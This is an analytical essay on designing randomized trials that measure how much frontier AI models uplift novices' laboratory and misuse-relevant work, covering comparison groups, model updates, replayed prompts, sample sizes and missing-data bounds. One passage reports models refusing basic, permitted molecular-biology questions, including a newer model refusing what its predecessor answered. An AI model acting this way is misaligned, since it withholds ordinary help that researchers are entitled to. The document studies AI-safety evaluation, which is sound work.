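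METR's interviews show that developers dislike working without AI, but not that they have become worse at it. Its estimates can't settle whether they have, because each is a ratio of the time taken with AI to the time taken without it. Suppose a task took 100 minutes without AI in early 2025. If a later estimate showed that AI reduced the time by 18%, the task could now take 82 minutes with AI and still take 100 without it. It could also take 98 minutes with AI and 120 without, because the developer is out of practice.

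In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of how much people gain from AI, since the question was hypothetical and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. It suggests repeating the question and actually taking AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. Researchers could then compare their performance with that of respondents who kept AI. This would provide an unaided group and show how much each person needed to be paid to join it.

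Younger participants may never have learned to work without AI. For a laboratory task, they would probably lack general skills, such as finding a reliable method in a paper or checking one source against another. Researchers could let the comparison group practise these skills before the trial. The group's performance may then be closer to how people worked before chatbots, but it would be further from how most people would cope if they lost access to AI tomorrow.

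AI also changes which tasks people attempt. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. One METR employee proposed 8 code changes and would not have made the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the time all 8 would have taken by hand.

Suppose someone uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. If the chart was only a minor convenience, she would have skipped it without AI and done something else, so the nine-hour difference doesn't measure how much time AI saved her.

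Becker and colleagues reduced this problem by having developers specify their tasks before the coin flip. Misuse studies go further by giving everybody the same task. But an attacker with AI might choose a different route to his goal, such as one with more computer work and less laboratory work. If researchers make both groups follow the same route, they miss whatever AI adds by helping him choose a better one. Letting participants choose would capture that benefit, but the two groups might then succeed at different things, and the researchers would have to decide how to compare those results.

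### Keeping novices from AI for a limited time

Despite the problems with developers, researchers can still keep novices away from AI for a few hours at a time. In the Active Site trial, which blocked AI on the study's devices and network, participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. The comparison group had to work without AI for up to 156 supervised hours, but the trial didn't stop them from using it for their own studies or jobs.

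In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti writes that the main barrier to more such trials is a shortage of people who can run them well, especially on the operational side, not cost. He would like new trials every six months, which assumes that researchers can keep finding novices willing to join. In the version published by METR, he also writes that the trial helped establish how well novices do in a laboratory, which had been a major point of disagreement. Researchers could not have learned this if everyone in the trial had AI.

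Keeping AI out of the comparison group is harder when the task takes longer. Participants in a two-day written exercise have only one evening to consult a chatbot unobserved, while those in an eight-week study have dozens. Paskov and colleagues note that short, tightly controlled studies are better at keeping AI out of the comparison group, but longer ones are closer to how people use AI in reality. A two-day study leaves out the weeks of failed attempts and corrections that a real laboratory project would involve.

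Good incentives can make longer trials more reliable. Several experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed preferred to give participants reasons to follow the rules rather than rely only on catching violations. Paying participants for attendance encourages compliance better than paying them for success, which would give the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly.

Keeping experienced specialists away from AI would be much harder in a study lasting several months, because researchers would have to hire them away from their usual work or ask them to do that work without AI.

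## How long a result lasts when models and users change

Researchers who can keep AI away from the comparison group may still be unable to keep it constant for the assisted group. Providers update their models, change their safeguards and withdraw old versions, and users become more skilled. METR found that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% in the first half of 2025. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes a later statement from METR, which thought that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though it had only very weak evidence of how much more. Better models and more practised developers could each explain such a change, and comparing one year with another can't separate their effects.

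### Changes during a study

A chatbot consists of a model, the instructions its provider adds, filters on requests and answers, and tools such as a place to run code. Providers can change any of these without announcing it, as interviewees told Paskov and colleagues. One interviewee who was designing a cyber study noticed a model refusing more requests than before, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

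Refusals can also vary without any announced update. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. When the researcher asked several models about a laboratory method, Claude Opus 5 answered, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A newer model can therefore be less useful to a biologist than the one it replaces, though one question isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

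Sometimes a model becomes unavailable. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. Any trial of Fable 5 under way that afternoon would have lost its assisted condition.

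Whether a change during a trial spoils the comparison depends on which participants it affects. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 30% with model M, and an update halfway through the trial raises the rate with M to 40%. If everyone works over the same weeks, the assisted group's success rate might be 35%, for a measured uplift of 15 percentage points. The comparison is still fair because participants were randomly assigned to have M or not. But the 15 points measure the effect of access to M as it changed over those weeks, while the version on sale when the trial ends has an uplift of 20 points.

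An update that affects only some participants distorts the result more. Suppose the trial compares M with an older model, and the true success rates are 30% with M and 27% with the older model. Halfway through, the older model's provider tightens its filters, and only 21% of the remaining participants in that group succeed. The group's average drops to 24%, so M's measured advantage doubles from 3 points to 6. The extra 3 points come from the tighter filters rather than a difference in capability.

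Unequal updates within the assisted group cause a different error. If a provider updates the model for its heaviest users first, those users may do better than the rest because they have a better model. Researchers who didn't know about the update might conclude that practice makes AI more useful. Paskov and colleagues point out that the treatment then differs within the group, which violates the consistency assumption.

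In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues let the assisted group use any model from three companies and switch between them. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, counted four new frontier models launched while the trial ran, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The trial therefore measured the effect of having those companies' models that summer, rather than the effect of any single model. Tasks also opened on scheduled dates, so a model released in August could have helped more with the later tasks than with the earlier ones. Some of the variation between tasks in AI's apparent effect might reflect those dates.

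Researchers can catch some unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same test questions every day and saving the answers. They should also keep every prompt and reply, along with any version number the provider supplies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that studies of closed models cannot be reproduced without such logs.

### The same decisions with newer models

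Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the trial's last session. By then, developers had begun to replace the models it tested. Judging whether its finding of little uplift still held required working out which failures came from the models and which from the participants.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, attempted this in November 2026 for DNA assembly, a task on which the assisted group had done slightly worse than the internet-only group. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then assemble the DNA by hand. Of the 77 assisted participants, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis coded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so 44 people appeared to have known what to do but failed in the lab.

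However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues used participants' notebooks to find out what each person had put into the final attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

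The higher figure is uncertain because it is based on only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the others, who would then have done worse at the bench even with the right materials.

These counts also cover only the assisted group, so they don't show how much uplift better advice would have produced. Suppose a better model had led all 60 people to a workable choice, and nothing else had changed. If the additional 31 people had also succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, 14 points more than in the internet-only group. If those 31 had succeeded half as often, the completion rate would have been 24%, about 5.5 points more than in the internet-only group.

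An improvement on one task can also affect the trial's main outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. If twice as many people assembled the DNA, and the additional people did as well on the other two tasks as the original group, the share completing all three would double from about 5% to 10%.

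Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice of mid-2025 and 2026 models on these decisions and found that the newer models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces of DNA and the right method where a 2025 model had gotten both wrong. The 2025 models also performed much worse with badly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with better models could find greater uplift. That inference is reasonable for decisions made at a computer, but a model that chooses the right pieces of DNA won't necessarily help with steps that depend on a participant's manual skill.

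### Replaying old prompts

Researchers can test a new model on old decisions by giving it the messages and files that participants sent during a trial, then grading its replies against those the participants received. The Active Site trial probably produced roughly 65,000 prompts that could be used this way, since assisted participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions each.

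Replay is cheap because researchers don't have to recruit anyone or stock a laboratory. Both conditions remain feasible after a provider withdraws the old model, because the transcripts contain its replies and researchers can generate the new model's. The estimand is the change in the quality of advice when the prompt stays the same.

What replay can't show is what the participant would have done with the better advice. Let $x_1$ be her first prompt and $m(x_1)$ the old model's reply. Her second prompt, $x_2$, depends on both:

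$$x_2 = h(x_1, m(x_1))$$

Here $h$ stands for the way she reacts. With the new model $n$, her second prompt would have been

$$x_2' = h(x_1, n(x_1))$$

Nobody observed $x_2'$. If researchers send $x_2$ to the new model instead, it must answer a follow-up to advice it never gave. Suppose each new reply has a 20% chance of changing what the user writes next. By the tenth prompt, there is only a $0.8^9$, or 13%, chance that the recorded conversation is still the one she would have had.

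Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the old conversation up to a chosen decision and using the new model to generate only the next reply. This tests whether the new model would detect the old model's error. But because each decision starts from the old history, researchers can't add up the improvements over eight weeks. A participant who was given the right answer in week three might have finished in week four, or might have reached a harder step sooner and got stuck there. She might also have rejected it, as some novices appeared to do in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

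Old prompts also reflect how people used AI at the time. Someone with a newer model might hand over a whole file and ask for a complete plan instead of asking 20 short questions. Replaying the old prompts would miss any uplift that depends on this new way of working.

A related test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), gave AI agents the records that a professional laboratory had at each of 20 real decision points, withheld what the laboratory did next, and asked the agents to choose the next step. (LabBench is different from LAB-Bench, the question set that appears earlier.) GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

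These results suggest that the progress Rodriguez and colleagues found may not extend to every decision in a laboratory. They also show how much a model's performance can depend on what its user thinks to mention, and a replay holds that information fixed. But LabBench comes from Gamow Labs, a company that works on such systems, and each agent attempted each task only once. The grading also rewards agreement with what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea could lose points.

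Researchers have to let people use a new model to observe how they react to it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of $8 / 4.4 \approx 1.8$.

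This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Both groups also work in the same period, so any change in users' general skill affects both. If both models run in the same interface, researchers can hide which one a participant has, which reduces the effect of expectations. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered such blinding often infeasible when only one group has AI. However, the pilot's ratio measures only the difference between the two models. METR also publishes such notes with less review than its research posts. Anyone repeating the comparison in 2028 will need access to both models.

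### Users who keep learning

A trial measures what users can do with a model at their present level of skill. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people conflate two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now, and how well they would do if the model were released and they had several years to learn to use it. Developers often want to know the answer to the second.

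Let $Y(m, s)$ be a person's result with model $m$ and skill $s$ at using AI. A trial that compares M with an older model B today estimates

$$E[Y(M, s_{\text{now}})] - E[Y(B, s_{\text{now}})]$$

A decision about the longer term depends on the same difference with $s_{\text{later}}$ in place of $s_{\text{now}}$. In the invented example from earlier sections, 30% succeed with M today and 27% with B. If practice raised those figures to 45% and 35%, M's advantage would grow from 3 points to 10, but if it raised them to 45% and 44%, the advantage would shrink to 1. A trial that includes only today's users can't show which of these outcomes to expect.

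How much future learning matters depends on the baseline. Marginal risk covers only the period before attackers have an equally good alternative to M. If that period is four months, how well people can use M after three years matters little to the decision to release it. With a fixed-date baseline, later learning still counts, because the total danger keeps growing as people get better at using the models they have. The choice of baseline also matters for open-weight models, which people can keep and practise with for as long as they like.

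There is little direct evidence about how fast uplift grows with practice. Hong and colleagues tested whether people with more experience of AI gained more from it in cell culture and found no clear sign that they did (P = 0.12). This doesn't rule out a benefit from years of practice, because a trial of 153 people would detect only a large difference. All participants had also taken the same four-hour course, which may have reduced any advantage that experienced users had.

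Participants also gain laboratory skills during a study. Jia and colleagues estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks alone. They estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably and to recognise common failures each takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. If so, an eight-week trial ends while many participants are still learning to recognise common failures. Once they have learned, AI might help them more if they can describe what went wrong, or less if they no longer need to ask.

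Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested measuring participants' skill with AI, training them before the trial, and balancing the groups by previous experience. Extra training can make participants more like future users, but it can teach only techniques that somebody has already discovered. Researchers could also randomly assign the amount of training. If 30% of people with M succeeded after a four-hour course and 38% after a month of practice, a developer would at least know that the success rate was likely to rise. An 8-point difference is hard to detect with groups of 100, so the trial would need to be larger.

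### Keeping a version fixed

The most obvious remedy for changes to a model during a study is to prevent them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label each version clearly. Providers could also keep old versions available to researchers in a secure environment after withdrawing them from sale. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the version.

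Medical researchers already have reporting rules for AI tools that may be updated. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, including the version of the algorithm and the policy on updates. SPIRIT-AI, for trial protocols, requires researchers to plan how they will handle updates. But *Principles and Guidelines* points out that both assume a medical tool that stays much the same, whereas general-purpose AI systems change quickly.

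Pinning makes it clear which condition the assisted group had. It also lets researchers use the same model as a reference in later trials, which is safer than chaining many small comparisons. But it doesn't stop users from changing, and the pinned version may no longer be the one an attacker can use. If the provider strengthens the public version's safeguards in the second week, a trial of the old version overestimates what an attacker could get from the new one. A provider may also be unable to keep its promise, as the order concerning Fable 5 shows. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model without anyone's permission, though they also have to preserve the software around it.

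If developers freeze a health app for a trial lasting several years, it may be obsolete by the time the results appear. In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr and colleagues (2015) proposed instead testing the principle behind a digital treatment while its developers go on improving the product. The trial then estimates an average effect across versions, which is useful if every version works in essentially the same way and the effect changes only gradually.

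The Active Site trial resembles this design because participants could use whatever three companies offered. Such a trial works well for describing the risk from AI in a given period, but it is less suited to a decision about one model. The assumption of gradual change is also doubtful, because a single release can turn a chatbot that gives advice into an agent that does the work.

### Two trials a year, with benchmarks in between

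A laboratory trial takes many weeks to run, but a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore suggests that companies keep testing every model with benchmarks, and that researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean for people.

If higher benchmark scores reliably go with higher uplift, a developer can estimate the uplift of a model that nobody has tested in a trial. Suppose a model that scores 50% on a benchmark has a measured uplift of 4 points, and a later model that scores 60% has a measured uplift of 10. A straight line through these results gives an estimated uplift of 13 points for a new model that scores 65%.

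The estimate is only as good as the trials behind it. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on each measured uplift is about 12 points. Extending the line magnifies it:

$$12 \times \sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 19$$

The new model's uplift could then be anything from −6 to 32 points, even if the relationship really is a straight line. Several years of trials would narrow the range, but changes in people's skill over those years would alter the uplift that goes with a given score.

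The benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but that a set of harder tasks still does. Recent models have made most of their gains on these harder tasks. A developer could calibrate against them, but would have to switch to new ones as models master them, and a calibration for one set of tasks doesn't automatically carry over to another. Righetti himself observes that models beat most benchmarks within months.

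Results can also arrive long after a model's release. A model released just after a trial begins might not be tested until the next one six months later, and the Active Site results took almost another six months to appear. Righetti says his proposal applies only where a company can meaningfully reverse a release decision. A company can tighten a closed model's safeguards when a trial finds a problem, but it can't do this once it has published a model's weights. For closed models, he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the work can take months.

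Even for a closed model, the decision may become irreversible sooner than Righetti's schedule allows. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as the estimates for cyber capabilities suggest, an equally capable open model could be available before anyone reports on the closed one. A finding of high uplift would still be useful as a warning to developers about to publish the weights of a similar model.

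### Continuous recruitment

In a footnote, Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when evidence is needed constantly. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and add new models as companies release them. He writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is straightforward once the trial has participants.

Medicine has a well-developed version of this called the platform trial. Researchers run one trial for years under a common protocol, adding and dropping treatments while keeping a shared comparison group. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design to test many treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. In June 2020, it found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among the sickest patients, and hospitals quickly made the drug part of ordinary care. Patients who later received ordinary care therefore had better prospects than those who had received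 it in the spring. To judge a drug added afterwards, researchers had to compare the patients who received it with ordinary-care patients who entered the trial at the same time.

Non-concurrent controls are participants who joined the comparison group before a treatment was available. Their results are already on file, and using them would make the estimate more precise. Researchers running an uplift study have another reason to use them, since an internet-only group may be harder to recruit each year. The invented example below shows how using them can go wrong. Model B enters halfway through, and the example gives two possible results for model A in the second half.

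| Group | First half | Second half, equal trends | Second half, unequal trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Model A | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| Model B | Not yet released | 40% | 40% |

B's uplift is 14 points compared with internet-only participants from the same period. If researchers pool the internet-only results from both halves, with equal numbers in each, the comparison rate is 23% and B's uplift appears to be 17 points. The extra 3 points come from whatever improved everyone's performance between the halves, such as better instructional videos.

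Model A can help correct this because participants used it in both halves. In the equal-trend case, A's success rate rose by 6 points, so researchers can add 6 points to the old internet-only rate of 20% and again get 26%. This lets them use the early participants' data without distorting the result. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig et al., 2022) shows that such adjustments work if the trend is the same in all groups on the scale that the statistical model uses. The choice of scale matters because a rise that is equal in percentage points won't be exactly equal in odds.

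The assumption fails in the last column. A's success rate rose by 12 points, perhaps because people had become better at using AI, which would not have helped people without it. Adding 12 points to the old rate gives 32%, which would put B's uplift at 8 points. Combining this figure with the direct comparison would give an estimate between 8 and 14 points, making B look less dangerous than it is.

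In an uplift study, trends are likely to differ between groups, because growing skill with AI raises success mainly in the assisted groups, while contamination raises it in the internet-only group. If A's provider has withdrawn it by the second half, no model links the two periods, and the early internet-only participants add nothing to an adjusted estimate for B. An open-weight model that stays in the trial throughout would provide the link, but the estimate would still assume equal trends.

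Comparing each model only with participants from the same period avoids the assumption but requires more people. Four launches in eight weeks amount to about 26 a year. If each new model needed 77 assisted participants, as in the Active Site trial, researchers would have to recruit about 2,000 people a year, plus a comparison group. They would also need new participants for each test, since people would no longer be novices after eight weeks in a laboratory. A continuous trial would therefore have to select a few models, such as those whose benchmark scores jump. Righetti also considers a trial for every release infeasible and thinks testing several models together is more efficient.

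## Designing a study around feasible conditions

A trial can include only a few groups, so researchers should choose them to suit the decision the result will inform. They can do this in six steps: name the decision, write the estimand, list candidate comparison groups, check whether each is feasible, pilot the doubtful ones, and drop, replace or relabel those that fail.

Suppose a developer has finished training model M and wants to know how much it would increase novices' success on a harmless four-week laboratory task. The task stands in for one step towards a biological weapon.

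### The decision and the estimand

The developer can release M now with its ordinary safeguards, or hold it back until stronger ones are ready. If it holds M back, novices will still have the internet, open-weight models and the developer's previous model. Neither option leads to a world without AI, so the study's main comparison can't be with one.

The developer also has to decide what result would change its plans. For example, it might release M now only if the trial rules out an advantage of 10 percentage points or more over the best open-weight model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says developers should state which benchmark scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they chose those scores. The same practice makes sense for a trial, because a developer that picks its threshold after seeing the results can pick one that permits the release.

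The estimand is then

$$E[Y(M)] - E[Y(B)]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if a novice completes the task within four weeks and $B$ is the best open-weight model on the day the trial starts. Both groups also have the ordinary internet. The developer isn't sure that M's ordinary safeguards will hold, so it switches them off for the trial. The comparison group gets a copy of B that no longer refuses requests. A novice here means an adult who has never worked in a laboratory and has taken a short course on using AI.

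The estimand should also cover what happens after assignment, since some people will leave and others will break the rules. Drug-trial statisticians call these intercurrent events and choose in advance how to handle each one. Hong and colleagues did this for the Active Site trial. For the main outcome, they counted every participant in their assigned group, even those who left or broke a rule. That suits a release decision, because releasing a model gives people access to it without making them use it well, or at all. For the time people took to succeed, they estimated what would have happened if nobody had left, which requires assumptions about the people who did.

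### Checking the candidates

The developer considers five conditions it could create today, including M. It adds a sixth, the tools available in 2021, because its safety policy refers to that year.

| Condition | Can researchers assign it? | Would the attacker have it? | Could the world be like this? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | No, because people can't unlearn what they have learned since | No | No | Replace with the internet-only group |
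| Internet with AI blocked | Yes in supervised sessions, doubtful at home | He could avoid AI but has little reason to | No | Pilot, and relabel as "asked to work without AI" |
| Best open-weight model, refusals removed | Yes, though novices may struggle to run it | Yes, if he can find a modified copy | Yes, if the developer holds M back | Pilot, and use as the main comparison |
| Developer's previous model, as sold | Yes | Yes, with its safeguards on | Yes | Feasible, but drop from this study |
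| M, safeguards off | Yes | Only if the developer releases M and its safeguards fail | Yes | Use for the assisted group |
| M working alone | Only for planning done at a computer | Only if M is released and its safeguards fail | Yes | Relabel as a test of capability |

A trial can't include a condition that researchers can't assign, however many people they recruit. If researchers can assign a condition but it isn't feasible for the attacker or in the real world, as with the internet-only group, the trial still gives a valid estimate, but not of the effect of the developer's decision.

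The developer leaves out the previous model even though it passes every check. Its safeguards block most requests of this kind, so an attacker who couldn't get M would probably use the open-weight model instead. A feasible condition can still be the wrong one for the decision, and other decisions about the same model need other groups.

| Decision | Main comparison |
|---|---|
| Release M now or hold it back | M against the best open-weight model |
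| Move existing customers from the previous model to M | M against the previous model, both with public safeguards |
| Publish M's weights when M is already on sale | M without safeguards against M as sold |
| Judge whether M has crossed a threshold defined by 2021 | M against the internet-only group, plus an estimate of how that group differs from people in 2021 |
| Decide how closely to monitor customers who let M work unattended | M alone against the previous model alone |

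### Piloting the doubtful conditions

Two conditions may not be feasible with novices. Those told not to use AI may use it at home, and those assigned an open-weight model may be unable to get it running. The developer tries each condition with 20 people.

In the internet-only pilot, researchers count how many applicants withdraw on learning that they may have to work without AI, and how many participants use AI anyway. If 2 of the 20 participants admit to using it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. A pilot of this size can reveal that a condition is clearly unworkable, but it can't show that the condition will work in the main trial.

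In the open-weight pilot, several people spend their first sessions trying to install the model, so the researchers decide to offer it through the same chat window as M. One of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is to give both groups the same interface, so that a better interface doesn't look like a better model. But the comparison group now represents an attacker who has found a ready-made service, and its results probably overstate what a novice could do if he had to set up the model himself.

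An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as additional pilot participants. Piloting with agents could cheaply reveal unclear instructions or ways to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task, but not whether people will get bored, drop out, or use a chatbot outside the study sessions.

Pilots can also be a poor guide to how many people will succeed. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to plan their trial. Without AI, they expected success rates of 53% for cell culture (the actual rate was 55%), 58.5% for assembling DNA (actual 18%) and 42% for producing a virus (actual 12%). The researchers suggest larger pilots or longer trials. In the invented study, one success among 20 people would be compatible with any true rate from nearly 0% to 25%.

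### How many people each comparison needs

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates that researchers expect in the two groups, and $\bar p$ their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

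The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

| Success rate in the comparison group | Success rate with M | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 75 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 20% | 905 |

The two rows that start from 5% could describe a comparison with the internet-only group. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 75 people per group, but detecting a rise to 10% takes nearly six times as many. These group sizes are slight underestimates when few people succeed. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test with an exact one for that reason. An exact test needs about 10% to 20% more people here.

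The last two rows could describe a comparison with an open-weight model. Other things equal, a better comparison model leaves a smaller difference for researchers to detect. The comparison that best fits a release decision therefore tends to be the most expensive, which may help explain why so many trials use an internet-only group.

Suppose the developer expects 10% of novices to succeed with the open-weight model, and plans to give 200 people that model and 200 people M. It adds 75 people who have only the internet, to find out how hard the task is without AI. The trial then has 475 participants, plus extras to allow for dropouts.

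The calculation so far is for detecting a difference, but the developer's rule requires showing that the difference is below 10 points. If M adds nothing, a trial with 200 people per group has about a 90% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval wholly below 10 points. If M adds 5 points, which the developer would accept, the chance is only about one in three, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 680 people per group. A developer that plans a trial only to detect uplift may therefore be unable to clear a model whose true uplift is acceptable.

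### What another group costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. At that average, the invented trial of 475 people would cost $5.9 million. The true figure would be lower because most of the Active Site trial's costs were fixed, according to METR. If, for illustration, $1 million was fixed and the rest rose with the number of participants, each person would add about $5,900. The invented trial would then cost about $3.8 million, and a fourth group of 200 people using the previous model would add $1.2 million.

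Adding a model is easy if participants can choose from a menu of models, as they did in the Active Site trial, but estimating each model's effect separately requires a separate group of people for each model. Several new models can share one comparison group, so the second model requires 200 more people instead of 400.

Each additional comparison also creates another chance of a false positive. Researchers can limit this risk by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as supporting evidence. If the developer wanted two main comparisons and split the 5% error rate between them, each group would have to grow from 200 to about 240 people.

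### Rules for conditions that fail

A comparison condition that was feasible in the pilot can still fail weeks into the trial. If researchers wait until then to decide what to do, they may choose whatever makes the result look better. Before the trial starts, they should write down what will count as failure and what weaker claim they will make if it happens.

Researchers can derive the limit on contamination from the largest error the developer will accept. In the invented study, they expect success rates of 20% with M and 5% with the internet only, a difference of 15 points. If a share $c$ of the internet-only group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured difference shrinks by $15c$ points. The developer will accept an error of 2 points, so the limit is $2/15$, or about 13% of the group. Other limits are harder to derive and depend more on judgement.

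| What goes wrong | What the researchers do | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13% of the internet-only group use AI | Keep everyone in her assigned group, and report an estimate corrected for contamination separately | M compared with being asked to avoid AI |
| More than half of that group use AI | Publish the group's results without calculating an uplift | None about working without AI |
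| M changes for everybody on the same day | Continue, and record the date | The effect of M as it changed over the four weeks |
| M changes for some participants only | Restore the old version, or compare the progress people had made by that date | M's effect on early progress |
| A better open-weight model comes out | Continue with the old one | M compared with the best open-weight model on the starting date |
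| More than 5% of results are missing | Report worst-case bounds beside the main estimate | A range of possible uplifts |

The developer can mostly prevent changes to M by fixing the version, and the researchers can keep their own copy of the open-weight model. But neither can stop another company from releasing a better open-weight model. If that happens, nothing changes for the participants, and the estimate is as sound as before. However, the comparison group no longer has what an attacker would use, so the trial probably overstates how much M would help an attacker after that release.

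The people applying the rules shouldn't know how the groups are doing. Hong and colleagues changed their plans several times. On the second day, they relaxed the standard participants had to meet on the introductory task before moving on, because few were meeting it. After the trial ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the small volumes of material they had supplied made the original amount unrealistic. They did this before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new amount to favour one group. A separate committee of three people, who also didn't know which group each participant was in, judged who had attended enough sessions.

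### Bounds for missing results

Suppose 20 people leave early from each of the M and open-weight groups, and nobody knows whether they would have succeeded. Of the 180 who remain in each group, 36 (20%) succeed with M and 18 (10%) succeed with the open-weight model. Ignoring the people who left gives an uplift of 10 percentage points, which is right only if they would have done as well, on average, as those who stayed.

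Worst-case bounds avoid this assumption by considering every possible result for the missing people. If researchers know the results of a share $r$ of a group, and a share $s$ of those people succeeded, the success rate for the whole group is between

$$rs \quad \text{and} \quad rs + (1 - r)$$

The success rate with M is between 18%, if all the missing people failed, and 28%, if they all succeeded. With the open-weight model, it is between 9% and 19%. The uplift could be as low as $18 - 19 = -1$ point or as high as $28 - 9 = 19$ points. Losing a tenth of each group makes even the direction of the effect uncertain, and this range doesn't include sampling error.

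In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues counted 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the internet-only group as not completing the trial, because they had left early or missed too many sessions. If none of them was among the nine who finished the core tasks, and all their results were unknown, the same calculation shows that the difference between the groups could be from about −17 to +15.5 points. The published estimate was −1.4.

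If a study estimates the share of people who finish a task within the trial, as Hong and colleagues did, a participant who leaves the laboratory without finishing is correctly counted as a failure, and no bounds are needed to account for dropout. Bounds are needed if the claim is about attackers who would have kept going. Participants may leave because the task seems hopeless, which might also stop an attacker, but they may also leave for reasons that wouldn't, such as the start of a summer job.

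Exit interviews can therefore narrow the range. Suppose 15 of the 20 people who left each group gave up on the task, and 5 left for unrelated reasons. The researchers count the 15 as failures and treat only the 5 as unknown. The success rate with M is then between 18% and 20.5%, the rate with the open-weight model is between 9% and 11.5%, and the uplift is between 6.5 and 11.5 points. This relies on people giving their real reasons, but someone who found the work too hard may say they left because of their job.

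### From the stand-in task to the threat

Even a trial without any of these problems measures success at a harmless task. Suppose a real attack has four steps, and a novice using the open-weight model has an independent 10% chance of completing each one. His chance of completing all four is $0.1^4$, or 0.01%. The trial tests one step and finds that M doubles the success rate to 20%. If M helps with that step only, his overall chance doubles to 0.02%. If M doubles his success rate on every step, his overall chance rises 16-fold to 0.16%. The trial result is the same in both cases.

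Safety requirements make it hard to test the steps together. Hong and colleagues kept their tasks chemically and biologically unconnected to reduce the risk, so participants never joined them into one project. Specialists consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* described a similar trade-off with written plans, which let participants choose their own route because no one has to buy equipment for each option. Many of these specialists, however, considered plans a highly doubtful substitute for the real threat.

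Before they have results, researchers can at least find out how well people think the study's task stands in for the real one. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed surveying specialists and the people who will use the results, and recording in advance what each possible result would imply about the real world. The developer in the invented study could ask biosecurity specialists how much an uplift of 10 points should worry it. If their answers range from "hardly at all" to "a great deal", a more precise trial won't settle how worried the developer should be.

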